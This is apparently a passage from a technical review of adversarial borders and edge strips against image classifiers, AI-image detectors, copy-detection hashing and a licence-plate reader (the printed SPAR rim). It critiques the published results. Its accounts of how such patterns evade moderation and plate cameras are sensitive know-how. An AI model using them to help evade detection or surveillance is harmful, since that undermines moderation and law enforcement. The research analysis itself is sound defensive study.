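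With this method, a one-pixel border hardly mixes with the photograph beside it. The damage comes from mixing and shifting within the border. Either could be enough to weaken a pattern that the optimiser fitted to exact positions. Karmon and colleagues, for example, found that a shift of one pixel disabled their single-picture patches.

However, blending may account for only about half of the loss at this width. In the second row of the table, the border is unblended and Żołna and colleagues trained a new one for this arrangement, yet accuracy is 33.87% instead of 10.53%. The new border has 892 pixels and the old one 900, a difference too small to matter much.

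A likelier reason is the input size. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 produce a 7 × 7 grid of cells from a 224-pixel picture, but an 8 × 8 grid from a picture of 226 to 232 pixels. The extra row and column of cells are centred at the bottom and right edges, on the border or within a pixel of it. The larger input may therefore give the border extra influence, which it loses when the input returns to 224 pixels. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

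The third row describes a covering border. Żołna and colleagues reused the border from the second row, which they had optimised on complete, slightly shrunken photographs rather than full-size ones with their edges hidden. That may explain why the covering border does a little worse.

In the last row, they also reused the border they had trained without resizing. The 1.19% result therefore shows how well a border works after resizing it wasn't trained for. They didn't try training a border with the resizing step included, which might have worked better.

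### A four-pixel border on a full-size video

Even for the widest border, the 2018 test reduced the picture by only 3.4%, from 232 to 224 pixels. A full-size video shrinks far more when it is reduced to 224 lines. For example, a 1,920 × 1,080 video with a four-pixel border on each side starts at 1,928 × 1,088 pixels.

Each new line replaces 1,088 / 224 = 4.86 old ones, so the 4-pixel border becomes 4 / 4.86 = 0.82 pixels wide. If the program averages all the old pixels that fall within each new one, the top line of the result is 82% border and 18% picture.

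Averaging also removes most of the pattern. Each new pixel in the top line combines about 19 border pixels. If the red, green and blue values of these border pixels are each 0 or 1 at random, a typical value lies 0.5 from mid-grey before the reduction and about 0.11 after it. The picture's share of each new pixel dilutes the pattern further. The loss would be smaller if neighbouring border pixels had similar colours.

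Some programs save time by computing each new pixel from only the four old pixels nearest its centre. The top row then consists entirely of border colours, which stay stronger. But most of the border's pixels are ignored, so the classifier receives a sparse sample of the pattern.

The reduced video is 397 pixels wide. If the software keeps the middle 224 × 224, it cuts off about 86 columns on each side, including the left and right sides of the border. Only one line at the top and one at the bottom remain, 448 pixels in all, compared with 3,648 in the four-pixel border of the ImageNet experiment. Scaled up to the uploaded video, that border would be about 19 lines thick, so the 2018 success rates are weak evidence of how well a border four pixels wide in the uploaded file would work.

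### Compression

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and strong compression can leave visible edges between them. It represents each block as a sum of 64 patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard, and rounds the strength of each pattern. The rounding is coarsest for the finest patterns, because people notice errors in them least.

That rounding can partly undo a faint attack. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that both kinds of compression restored some of the accuracy lost to faint attacks, mainly by suppressing fine detail.

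A border should survive JPEG compression better than a faint change to every pixel, because its colours are much stronger. With the standard JPEG table, a quality of 85 rounds the strengths of the finest brightness patterns to multiples of about 30, so patterns weaker than about 15 are erased. If an attack randomly raises or lowers the brightness of each pixel by 16 levels, about two thirds of its finest patterns fall below that limit. A four-pixel border in random extreme colours fills half of each JPEG block along the top edge, and only about a fifth of its finest patterns are that weak. At a quality of 61, the lowest that Dell'Anna and colleagues found on Facebook, the faint attack loses almost all of its finest patterns and the border loses about half.

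A border's colour is more vulnerable than its brightness. Many JPEG files and most web videos store colour at half the resolution of brightness in each direction, so every square of 2 × 2 pixels shares one colour value. If the border is one pixel wide, each pixel along the top shares its colour value with the photograph below it.

Video compression may help preserve a constant border, because it stores most video frames as changes from nearby ones, and a border that never changes needs few corrections. A flickering border would need new data for every video frame and would probably lose more detail.

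These are estimates from how compression works. There appears to be no published test of an adversarial border before and after compression.

The effect of compression depends on whether it happens before or after the attack. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, compressed pictures first and then added faint changes. In one test with 100 classes, a ResNet-18 classified 8.5% of these pictures correctly, compared with 23.4% when the attack used uncompressed pictures. They attribute the difference to compression removing information and leaving the correct class with a smaller lead. Someone who uploads a file usually can't exploit this because the site compresses the picture after the attack, which Evans and colleagues note can weaken the attack.

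### Strips optimised to survive processing

An attacker who expects resizing and compression can include both in the optimisation. *Adversarial Deepfakes* (2020) describes this approach for faint changes to fake videos. The attack uses expectation over transformation, the technique behind the toaster sticker, and its random transformations include shrinking each picture and enlarging it again.

Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, applied the technique to strips along one edge. They attacked detectors that decide whether a picture is real or AI-made. Each strip covered the top or bottom 22% of the picture's height, about where a meme has its caption, and could change each pixel value by at most 16 levels out of 255. The program looked for the change d that minimises

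```
average over t of loss( f(t(x + d)), "real" )
```

where x is an AI-made picture, f is the detector, and t is a random simulation of resizing, JPEG-style compression or the distortions of a screenshot.

The AI-made pictures came from Stable Diffusion, with 100 pictures for each of ten text prompts. The real ones came from STL-10, a standard research collection. The main results are for a detector that adds one trained layer to CLIP's image encoder, with the strip at the bottom:

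| Attack | AUC | Accuracy | AI-made pictures passed as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.996 | 97.0% | 5.5% |
| New strip for each picture | 0.705 | 88.5% | 78.0% |
| One universal strip | 0.923 | 82.5% | 34.5% |

AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI-made picture a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The universal strip more closely resembles the 2018 border, and about a third of the AI-made pictures get past the detector with it.

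One figure in the table's row for separate strips must be wrong. Budhkar and colleagues describe their dataset as balanced. If half the pictures are AI-made and the detector misses 78% of those, its accuracy can't exceed 61%, yet the table gives 88.5%. The other two rows fit a test on 200 real and 200 AI-made pictures in which the detector got one real picture wrong. If it also got one real picture wrong in the test with separate strips, its accuracy there would be 60.75%.

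The error could also be in the 78% figure, and the paper's statistical check doesn't show whether it is. The check gives a 95% confidence interval of 28.9% to 42.2% for the share of AI-made pictures that pass as real under "attack". That range is consistent with the universal strip's result but excludes 78%, so it seems to support only the weaker result.

The clean results may also overstate how well the detector works. STL-10 pictures measure only 96 × 96 pixels, and Budhkar and colleagues enlarged them to 224 × 224. A detector could learn to tell enlarged, slightly blurred pictures from sharp ones without learning much about AI-made pictures in general. An attack on such a detector would only have to hide this difference, which might be unusually easy.

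The strips also differ from an adversarial border in that they faintly alter existing pixels along one edge, whereas a border adds or replaces pixels and can use any colour. They cover more than three times the share of the image that a four-pixel border covers on ImageNet. The detector gives one of two answers, so an attack has only one decision boundary to cross. The experiment shows that a pattern confined to one edge can cause errors after simulated processing, but not how much optimising through that processing helped, because the results include no strip optimised without it.

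Budhkar and colleagues acknowledge that real platforms may do things their simulation leaves out. Other researchers have used real uploads to test programs that examine AI-made pictures. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) describes a test set of 20,000 pictures, half of them AI-made, that went through platforms such as WhatsApp, Instagram and X two to six times. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) uses pictures sent through Facebook, Telegram and WeChat with default settings to test a method for identifying which model made them. A similar test for borders would be straightforward, but nobody seems to have published one for either older classifiers or models from 2025 and 2026.

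### Borders in copy detection

Besides classifiers, moderation uses copy detection, which compares an upload with material that moderators have already judged, usually using a short fingerprint called a hash. When Facebook released two of its hashing programs in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), it said it hashes terrorist propaganda after removing it and shares the hashes with other companies. Douze, Tolias and colleagues (2021), in *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge*, describe a Facebook system that combines conventional hashes with fingerprints from neural networks and compares billions of images a day with a database of hundreds of millions.

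There is no particular reason to expect a border trained to produce the label "maypole" to change such a fingerprint in a useful way. But copy detection still has to handle borders, because ordinary editing often produces them. *Simple Yet Efficient Content Based Video Copy Detection* (2018) gives the example of black bars that appear when someone changes a video's aspect ratio. The bars greatly increase the average difference between the pixels of two copies. The paper corrects for this by dividing the total difference by the number of pixels that differ instead of the total number of pixels.

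The test collections for copy detection therefore include borders. Douze and colleagues edited copies of pictures by adding padding, placing them over a larger background picture, or inserting them into a screenshot of a social network. For the final round of their competition, they added stripes and collages of other pictures around the original. Pizzi and colleagues' 2023 video collection also includes padding and screenshots, and *Counteracting temporal attacks in Video Copy Detection* (2025) still uses that collection.

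Both collections rely on *AugLy*, a software library that Papakipos and Bitton (2022) designed to imitate the edits people make online. One of its functions adds a caption band to a picture, as in a meme. Competitors could use the same library to make their systems ignore such edits. *Producing augmentation-invariant embeddings from real-life imagery* (2021) describes an entry whose training pictures included padding, caption bands and stripes.

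McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, tested hashes on 250,000 pictures with a plain black 30-pixel border. The border changed most of the hashes more than rescaling or strong compression did, but Apple's NeuralHash, which uses machine learning, stayed fairly stable.

With some hashing algorithms, borders also made the hashes of unrelated pictures more alike. Blockhash's hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in 49% of their bits on average, but in only 33% when both pictures have the same border. This could lead to false matches between harmless pictures and known material. McKeown and Buchanan suggest processing bordered pictures before hashing them.

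Some systems already remove borders. *A Similarity Alignment Model for Video Copy Segment Matching* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes the WeChat system that won one of the two tracks of the 2023 video competition. The system averages the outlines it finds in several video frames, which makes the straight edge of a border stand out from the moving scene. It also cuts off areas where pixel values vary little, repeating this until the picture stops shrinking or becomes too small.

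Developers use a similar step to clean training data. The pipeline in *LynnReal-Omni* (2026), a paper on a video generator, finds black borders by their brightness and lack of variation across several frames, so it doesn't mistake a dark scene for a border. It rejects any crop that would remove more than a quarter of the picture.

It is unclear whether such programs would remove an adversarial border. Its colours stay the same over time but vary strongly from pixel to pixel, so that depends on which kind of variation the program measures. The copy-detection collections don't test this either. Douze and colleagues included some adversarial pictures in their final round, but these altered the picture itself, in some cases clearly visibly, and had no optimised border.

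## A printed rim around a number plate

In a study from April 2026, Kalidasu and Ganapathy printed an adversarial border and tested it around the number plate of a real car. They call it the Street-legal Physical Adversarial Rim, or SPAR. A printed border has to work when a camera photographs it from different distances and angles and in changing light. SPAR is a white-box attack on fast-alpr, a free, open-source program for reading number plates.

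The rim hides no part of the plate, but it does hide a strip of the car around it. It is therefore a surrounding border for the plate and a covering border for the photograph as a whole.

### A detector and a reader

Fast-alpr works in two stages. The first network, the detector, takes the photograph and returns a box around the plate with a confidence score. The program crops the photograph to this box and passes the crop to a second network, the reader, which predicts a character for each position on the plate. Reading a plate is therefore a series of classifications, seven for the plate in this study.

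The detector receives the whole photograph, so the rim can always influence it, but the reader receives only the part inside the box the detector draws. If the box fits tightly around the plate, the program cuts the rim off before the reader starts, much as a centre crop removes the border from an uploaded picture. The rim could then succeed only by hiding the plate from the detector. It can cause a misreading only if the detector finds the plate and draws the box wide enough to include the rim.

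Kalidasu and Ganapathy made two rims. The disruption rim was meant to prevent a correct reading in any way, and the impersonation rim to make the program return the number of another plate they had chosen. The training loss has three parts:

- The detection part lowers the detector's confidence that there is a plate. It also rewards a box that surrounds the rim, so that the rim reaches the reader.
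- The reading part works like the loss for an ordinary border, applied to each character. It makes the correct characters less likely for disruption and the chosen plate's characters more likely for impersonation.
- The smoothness part, called total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. Penalising this sum favours larger areas of similar colour over pixel-sized noise.

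The training set had only 240 photographs. In each one, the program distorted the rim to match the perspective of the plate, so the pattern had to work from many camera positions. This is a form of expectation over transformation. The rim is universal in a narrower sense than the ImageNet border of 2018, since it only has to work across photographs of the same plate, which is enough for someone who wants to hide one car.

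### What the printed rims did

For the main physical test, Kalidasu and Ganapathy photographed the car from a grid of distances and horizontal angles in four lighting conditions. They varied the vertical angle in a separate series and took control photographs without a rim. In a digital test, software inserted the rims into photographs.

| Result | Disruption rim | Impersonation rim |
|---|---|---|
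| Fall in correct readings, digital | 72.5% | 56.7% |
| Fall in correct readings, printed | 49.2% | 39.8% |
| Chosen plate returned, digital | Not a goal | 15.9% |
| Chosen plate returned, printed | Not a goal | 13.8% |
| Fall in detector's confidence, digital | 23.4% | 3.8% |
| Fall in detector's confidence, printed | 17.8% | 3.2% |

The study's abstract gives higher figures, a 60% fall in accuracy and an 18% impersonation rate "under optimal conditions". The fall in accuracy is for the disruption rim, which did best in full sunlight, and the impersonation rate is for a different rim, which did best at dusk, when the program returned the chosen plate 17.8% of the time.

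The falls in correct readings appear to be relative to the control, so a 60% fall would mean 40 correct readings with the rim for every 100 without it.

Impersonation is harder because every character has to match the chosen plate. If that plate differed from the real one in all seven positions and the attack's success on each character were independent, the rim would have to produce the right character about 78% of the time to reach a success rate of 17.8%. The impersonation rim also caused many errors that didn't produce the chosen number, which fits the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks in other experiments.

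Printing seems to have weakened the disruption rim considerably. The impersonation rim lost little effectiveness on average, and at dusk the printed version did slightly better than the digital one. The digital and physical tests used different photographs, and only the physical test varied the real light, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to printing alone.

#### Flash at night

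Both rims worked poorly in the dark with a camera flash. Number plates are retroreflective, meaning they send light back towards its source, so the plate was much brighter than the printed rim. The disruption rim even helped the program, raising correct readings by 35% and reducing missed plates by 44.3% and misreadings by 22%. These must be relative changes, because changes in percentage points would add up to zero, so the study's other figures for changes are probably relative too.

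Kalidasu and Ganapathy attribute this result to the part of the loss that rewards a box around the rim. In the control photographs, the detector often failed to locate the plate, although the reader could probably have read it. The rim may have solved that problem by drawing the detector's box to the right place. They call this a partial success and suggest that a reflective rim might achieve a full one, but they didn't test such a rim. The attack was meant to prevent correct readings, so the result is a failure.

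### Distance and angle

Kalidasu and Ganapathy found no obvious relation between the rims' success and the viewing angle. They tested for one with distance correlation, a statistic that ranges from 0, when two quantities are independent, to 1. To estimate how large it could get by chance, they shuffled the camera positions 10,000 times, and 99% of the shuffles gave a value below about 0.13.

Without a rim, the detector's confidence had a correlation of 0.53 with distance and 0.135 with angle, so the program depended heavily on distance and barely, if at all, on angle. With the rims, the correlations with angle were 0.11 to 0.16, still close to the chance level. The correlations with distance remained high, at 0.46 to 0.60 for the detector's confidence and the reading errors.

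They conclude that the attack has "negligible dependence on camera geometry" and attribute the effect of distance to the plate reader itself. The evidence is reasonable for angle but weaker for distance, because the statistic measures how the final result varies with distance, not how much the rim changes that result at each distance. Suppose the plate reader reads nearby plates well and distant ones badly, and the rim works only on nearby ones. The nearby results would get worse and the distant ones would stay bad, so the correlation with distance would fall even though the rim's effect depended strongly on distance.

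The published correlations are also hard to reconcile. For the impersonation rim, the correlation between confidence and distance is 0.566, higher than the control's 0.534, yet the reported change is a decrease of 0.010. The comparisons may have used different sets of photographs.

The small detector often missed the plate from far away even without a rim, so Kalidasu and Ganapathy used a larger one from the same YOLOv9 family for the main test. The disruption rim lowered the small detector's confidence by 20.5% on average and the larger one's by 14.2%. In full sunlight, the reductions were 31.2% and 22.0%. About 70% of the effect on confidence therefore carried over to the larger detector, but transfer between closely related models is much easier than transfer to an unrelated one.

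### Why the rims look like writing

The finished rims contain large shapes that resemble "w", "3", "M" and East Asian characters. To investigate where these shapes came from, Kalidasu and Ganapathy trained new rims without the smoothness penalty, the perspective distortion, or both, and tested them digitally.

Removing the smoothness penalty increased correct readings under the disruption attack by 98.7% and almost completely disabled the impersonation attack. Removing the perspective distortion increased correct readings by 107% and cut successful impersonations by 70.4%. If the full disruption rim leaves 27.5 correct readings out of every 100 in the control, these versions leave about 55 and 57, so they still cause many errors.

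Without the smoothness penalty, the program fitted the rim too closely to its training photographs and produced noisy patterns with strong contrasts between neighbouring pixels. A small change of viewpoint can disrupt such a pattern because it depends on the exact position of each pixel. Larger shapes are less affected by camera movement.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy think the shapes also work by triggering the features that the reader uses to recognise real characters. This is plausible, since a reader has to respond to strokes and curves, and some of the patches that Karmon and colleagues made in 2018 resembled their target objects. But the tests show only that the smoother rims work better. Confirming the explanation would require measuring which of the reader's internal features respond to the rim.

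### Earlier attacks on plate readers

Zhang, Qin and Pan (2024) had already used a rim around a number plate in *LPLA*. Their rim attacked only the detector, and they had just one physical test image. Kalidasu and Ganapathy list the LPLA rim's digital success rate as 95.6%, compared with SPAR's 72.5%. The first figure measures success at hiding the plate from a detector, and the second measures the fall in correct readings by a complete program, so comparing them gives little evidence of which rim is stronger. SPAR's main advance is the range of conditions in its physical test.

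In 2019, Zha, Meng and colleagues, in *RoLMA*, used light instead of print, shining small spots on the plate to fool HyperLPR, another open-source reader. They filmed the car from two to three metres away, at horizontal angles of up to 30 degrees, and from above. HyperLPR misread 843 (91.43%) of the 922 pictures left after they removed blurred video frames.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy list this 91.43% as a physical impersonation rate, next to their own 17.8%. But it counts pictures that the program misread, and Zha and colleagues aimed to change one character, turning a B into a 2. They also stayed close to the plate and shone their light on the characters, while SPAR has to influence the reader from outside the plate.

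The light-spot study includes a control that SPAR lacks. Random spots, added digitally to 2,000 pictures, fooled HyperLPR only 1.9% of the time, so the careful placement of the spots caused nearly all the errors. Kalidasu and Ganapathy compared their printed rims only with a bare plate. A rim with a plain colour or a random pattern might also disturb the detector, and the 60% fall includes any such effect. Rims trained without smoothness or perspective were less effective, which suggests that the pattern matters a great deal but doesn't show how much an untrained rim would disturb the detector.

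### Whether the rim is legal

Kalidasu and Ganapathy cite Texas legislation and court decisions to argue that SPAR is legal on the state's roads because it neither alters nor obscures the plate. No court appears to have ruled on an adversarial rim.

A federal appeals court decided one case in their favour. In *United States v. Granado*, Judge Duhé (2002) held that a plate frame partly hiding the name of the issuing state did not break Texas law on the facts of that case. The legislature widened the law in 2003. In *United States v. Contreras-Trevino*, Judge Garwood (2006) ruled for the same court that a plate frame can count as a "covering", and that the amendment had undermined the earlier decision. The frame in that case hid half of the word "TEXAS" and parts of the plate's design.

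SPAR doesn't hide any part of the plate, so the 2006 ruling doesn't settle whether it is legal in Texas. The current law may be a bigger obstacle. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2195*, in force since September 2023, prohibits a plate that has a covering "or other material" that "distorts angular visibility or detectability". A prosecutor could argue that a rim designed to hide a plate from a detector distorts its detectability. A driver could answer that the rim is beside the plate and that people can see the plate clearly.

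The argument is harder to make in Florida. The Florida Legislature's *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025) covers material placed "onto or around" a plate that interferes with detecting or recording the plate's details. Police there still accept ordinary thin plate frames that hide neither the number nor the registration sticker, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida license plate law* (2025). An adversarial rim differs because it is meant to interfere with recording.

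### What the test means for cameras on the road

The attack cost less than $100, and commercial AI coding assistants wrote all the software. Kalidasu and Ganapathy regard this as the most worrying result, because it lowers the skill an attacker needs. They withheld the code partly because they worried that someone could use an AI assistant to adapt it to commercial systems. The attack still required the model's weights, though. Anyone can download fast-alpr's weights, but the makers of commercial readers usually keep theirs private.

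The test used one vehicle, one plate and one reading program. It shows that a printed border can disrupt a modern plate reader outdoors without covering the plate, but not how often the method would work on another plate, whose characters might be harder to disrupt, or on another car, where the plate's surroundings are different. Kalidasu and Ganapathy don't claim that their designs would work on other plates, cars or readers.

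Deployed cameras also work under conditions that the test left out. Many use infrared light, in which differently coloured inks can look alike, and Kalidasu and Ganapathy leave infrared cameras to future work. A camera may also take several pictures of each passing car, so a rim that often causes a single picture to be misread may hide the car much less reliably. If each of five pictures independently had a 40% chance of a correct reading, at least one would be correct 92% of the time. The real figure would be lower because pictures taken moments apart tend to be misread together, and the system would still have to choose which reading to trust.

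There is evidence that other physical attacks can fool commercial readers. The attack in *CIAplates* (Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2026) succeeded against OpenALPR, Plate Recognizer and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL by changing less than 6.2% of a plate's area. It used a digital plate with an electronic display and altered the plate itself, which gives an attacker a much greater advantage than altering the space around it.

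A demonstration from September 2026 suggests that fooling a plate reader without altering the plate itself can be hard. Donut Media, which makes car videos, and noRecognition, which sells adversarial patterns for clothing, tried to fool a reader from Flock Safety, whose cameras are used in the United States. According to Carscoops (2026), they barely succeeded, and only after wrapping much of the car, including some of its windows, in a pattern. This was a single demonstration with a different design, so it doesn't rule out that a thin rim could work. Nobody seems to have published a test of a printed rim on a deployed commercial reader or on a vision-language model from 2025 or 2026.

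## Why pixels at the edge can decide the answer

A border a few pixels wide can outweigh the rest of a photograph in a network's classification, even though the object is usually in the middle. Much of this influence comes from properties of the networks that would let strong pixels affect the result from anywhere in the picture. There is little evidence that being at the edge increases this influence, and the edge seems to be a poor place from which to attack convolutional networks.

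### Strong pixels in a linear model

In a linear model whose weights all have the same size, how far an attacker can move the score depends only on the sum of the changes. A surrounding border one pixel wide has 900 pixels with three values each, all free over the whole range from 0 to 1. A faint attack that changes every value in the photograph by four brightness levels out of 255 has a smaller total:

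```
border, 1 pixel wide:         900 * 3 * 1     = 2,700
faint change of every value:  150,528 * 4/255 = 2,361
```

Faint attacks of that strength usually fool undefended networks, so the border's success is less surprising than its size suggests. But the comparison overstates the border's effect, because 2,700 is the distance between the worst possible border and the best. Starting from mid-grey, each value can move by only half the range, for a total of 1,350. That is as much as changing every value in the photograph by 2.3 levels. From the same starting point, a border four pixels wide reaches 5,472, or about 9 levels.

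The same model explains why random noise had only a weak effect in the 2018 experiment. Random values help about as often as they hurt, so their effects mostly cancel. The typical total is about 15, roughly 1% of the total for the best one-pixel border.

Unlike the model in this calculation, real networks don't weight all pixels equally, and a pixel's effect needn't grow in proportion to its change. The border and the picture can also interact, which is impossible in a linear model. And because all the weights in the calculation have the same size, changing 900 pixels in the middle would work as well as changing 900 at the edge.

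### Averaging over positions

Each cell in the final 7 × 7 grid of ResNet-50 has its own set of feature values. The network averages every feature over the 49 cells and computes each class score as a weighted sum of the averages. Both steps are linear, so the result is the same as measuring the evidence for a class in each cell and averaging that:

```
score for class c = (e_1 + e_2 + ... + e_49) / 49 + constant
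```

Here e_1 to e_49 are the amounts of evidence for class c in the 49 cells. Their order makes no difference, so evidence in a corner counts as much as evidence in the centre.

Suppose a cat fills 16 cells in the middle and each provides 12 units of evidence for "cat". A border runs through the 24 outer cells and produces 9 units of evidence for "maypole" in each. Leaving out the constants, the scores are

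```
cat:      16 * 12 / 49 = 3.9
maypole:  24 *  9 / 49 = 4.4
```

The network labels the picture "maypole", although the evidence for the cat is as strong as before. Feature values have no fixed upper limit, so even one cell could decide the label if it held 200 units. *PatchGuard* (2020), a paper on defences, relies on similar reasoning. If each cell depends on only a small part of the picture, an attacker who controls a few cells has to give them abnormally high feature values to change the label.

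In ResNet-50, information spreads through dozens of layers, so a cell in the middle can also respond to pixels at the edge. A border might therefore work partly by weakening the evidence for the cat, which the example holds constant.

Averaging features across positions can't be the whole explanation, because targeted borders work almost as well on VGG-16, which doesn't average them. Its first dense layer has a separate weight for every feature at every position, so it could learn to ignore the edges. But ordinary training does little to encourage this, since the edges of photographs often contain useful background.

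### Attention in vision transformers

The squares of a vision transformer exchange information through a mechanism called attention. Each one has a query, a list of numbers that the model compares with a similar list, the key, of every square. The better the match, the more information comes from that square:

```
share of square j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + ... + e^(s_196))
```

Here s_j measures how well the query matches the key of square j. If all 196 squares match equally well, each contributes 0.5%. If one square scores 10 points higher than the rest, it contributes 99%, wherever it is in the picture.

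Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, explain how an attacker can exploit this. The queries tend to form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. Moving a single key towards the queries can make it the best match for most of them. To test this, they placed an adversarial patch over exactly one 16 × 16 square in the top left corner and computed a new patch for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One version of the attack only raised the usual loss, while another was also designed to draw attention to the patch. The table shows the accuracy that remained. DeiT is a vision transformer with a different training recipe.

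| Model | Input size | No attack | Usual loss | Loss that also targets attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 80.6% | 49.0% | Not applicable |
| ViT-B | 224 | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B | 224 | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B | 384 | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 384 | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The patch covers 0.5% of the smaller input and 0.17% of the larger one. *Patch-Fool* (2022) also targets attention through a single square patch and concludes that vision transformers aren't necessarily more robust than convolutional networks.

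An attack with the usual loss tends to miss this weakness. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through the attention shares is typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the information the squares pass on. Testing with a border trained like the 2018 one might therefore make a transformer look safer than it is.

The best evidence that attention causes the weakness comes from experiments that alter attention. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) divided every match score by a constant greater than 1 before computing the shares. With a constant of 2, a 10-point lead shrinks to 5 points and the share falls from 99% to 43%. The change made the transformers harder to fool and rarely reduced their accuracy on clean pictures. The researchers also attacked MLP-Mixer, a network that divides the picture into squares but has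 no attention. One adversarial patch fooled it on 31.4% of pictures, about as often as a ResNet-50 (30.6%) and half as often as a small DeiT (61.5%).

These experiments used patches that fill whole squares, whereas a covering border four pixels wide fills only a quarter of most squares it touches. Controlling only part of a square seems to weaken the attack without preventing it. When Gu and colleagues placed the patch without aligning it to the squares, it still fooled the small DeiT on 47.9% of pictures.

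Moving a finished patch weakens the attack much more. Patches for the small DeiT worked only 0.3% of the time after a shift of one pixel, compared with about 8% after a shift of one whole square. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) calls this need for exact alignment a serious obstacle to practical attacks. A border's fixed position avoids the problem unless an upload pipeline resizes or crops the picture.

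### Whether the edge is a good place to attack

Gu and colleagues also attacked different positions in the picture, computing a new patch for each one. The attack worked about equally well at every position on a small DeiT, but on a ResNet-18, patches near the centre caused misclassification much more often than those near the edge.

ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the middle, which could explain the ResNet result. To check, the researchers selected photographs with the subject in a corner, and the centre was still the better place to attack. They suggest that central pixels affect more of the network's units. The geometry supports this, since a 3 × 3 filter covers an interior pixel from nine positions, a side pixel from six and a corner pixel from four, and the difference can build up over many layers.

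A thin line isn't an especially effective shape for an attack. *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (Botocan, Meier and Dolamic, 2024) compared scattered pixels with rows, columns, diagonals and small blocks, in attacks that changed up to 16 pixels and relied only on querying the model. Scattered pixels worked best on five of the six models and blocks on the sixth. The lines could lie anywhere in the picture, so the study didn't test borders specifically.

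#### The effect of padding

Convolutional networks treat the edge of an image differently in one respect. A filter centred on an outermost pixel extends beyond the image, so the network first adds a margin of artificial values, called padding. Most image classifiers pad with zeros.

*On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2023) studied how padding affects attacks that faintly alter the whole picture. The researchers trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes, using one of four kinds of padding: zeros, a mirror image of the edge ("reflect"), copies of the outermost pixels ("replicate") or pixels from the opposite side ("circular"). They then attacked 1,000 pictures and measured where the successful attacks changed the pictures most.

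The answer depended on how they limited the attack. Under an ℓ∞ limit, which caps the change to each pixel value separately, the changes were fairly even across the picture except at or near the outermost pixels. Two gradient attacks, APGD-CE and to a lesser extent FAB, changed those pixels more than the rest, while the query-only Square Attack changed them less. The pattern was similar for all four kinds of padding.

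Under an ℓ2 limit, which caps the combined size of all changes, the changes were mostly in the centre, including with the zero padding that ResNet-50 uses. The exception was APGD-CE on networks with reflect or replicate padding, where the edges also changed more. An ℓ2 limit is a better test of the value of edge pixels, because any change there leaves less of the limit for other pixels.

Removing the padding lowered accuracy under APGD-CE with an ℓ∞ limit from 15.2% to 9.8%, which suggests that padding isn't the main weakness. But removing it also shrank the network's final grid from 8 × 8 to 4 × 4 cells, which may have affected the result. Gavrikov and Keuper caution that they used only CIFAR-10 and one small architecture.

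### What the heatmaps show

In 2018, Żołna and colleagues used Grad-CAM to produce heatmaps of the image regions that contribute to ResNet-50's class scores. In the few examples they published, the heatmap covers the object in the original photograph and moves to the border when one is added. They conclude that the network focuses on the borders of attacked images.

Grad-CAM multiplies the grid of values for each feature by one number and adds the results:

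```
heatmap = max(0, a_1 * B_1 + a_2 * B_2 + ... + a_V * B_V)
```

B_v is the grid for feature v, and a_v is the gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, averaged over all positions. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) points out that this averaging can make the heatmap highlight places the network didn't use.

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) modified a network similar to VGG-16 to block all information from the bottom 54 rows of the picture, 24% of its area, and trained it on ImageNet. Grad-CAM still highlighted parts of the blocked area, even though they could not affect the network's output.

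This fault probably doesn't affect the 2018 heatmaps. ResNet-50 averages each feature over all cells, so the feature's gradient is the same at every position in the last convolutional layer, and Grad-CAM loses no information by averaging the gradients. If Żołna and colleagues used that layer, as is usual, their heatmaps show the same kind of per-cell evidence as the cat example.

The heatmap is also too coarse to separate a three-pixel border from the photograph beside it, because each cell corresponds to about 32 pixels of the picture. A cell's value can depend on pixels far outside that area. A heatmap for "maypole" doesn't show whether the evidence for the correct class has become weaker.

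Heatmaps often disagree with direct tests and with one another. The original *Grad-CAM* paper (2016) compared its heatmaps with how much the score changed when parts of the picture were covered. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 is perfect agreement, although three rival methods did worse. Gu and colleagues used a simpler heatmap, based on the gradient at each pixel, and the adversarial patch hardly showed up on ResNets. For the correct class, the largest gradient lay inside the patch in only 0.17% of cases on a ResNet-50, less than the 0.5% expected from the patch's area.

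It is clear even without a heatmap that the optimised border causes the wrong label, because the photograph is unchanged and a black border does little harm. How the border does this is still an open question. One test would be to put it around a plain grey picture. If the "maypole" score stayed high, the border alone would be enough to produce it, and if the score fell, the attack would also depend on the photograph. No such test seems to have been published.

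### Faint changes confined to the edge

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks from Image Boundary*, Alrasheedi and Zhong changed only the edge but tried to keep the change invisible. The attack starts by applying the fast gradient sign method to the outermost ring of pixels alone, one step at a time. If it hasn't succeeded within 15 steps, it returns to the original picture and tries again with a strip one pixel wider.

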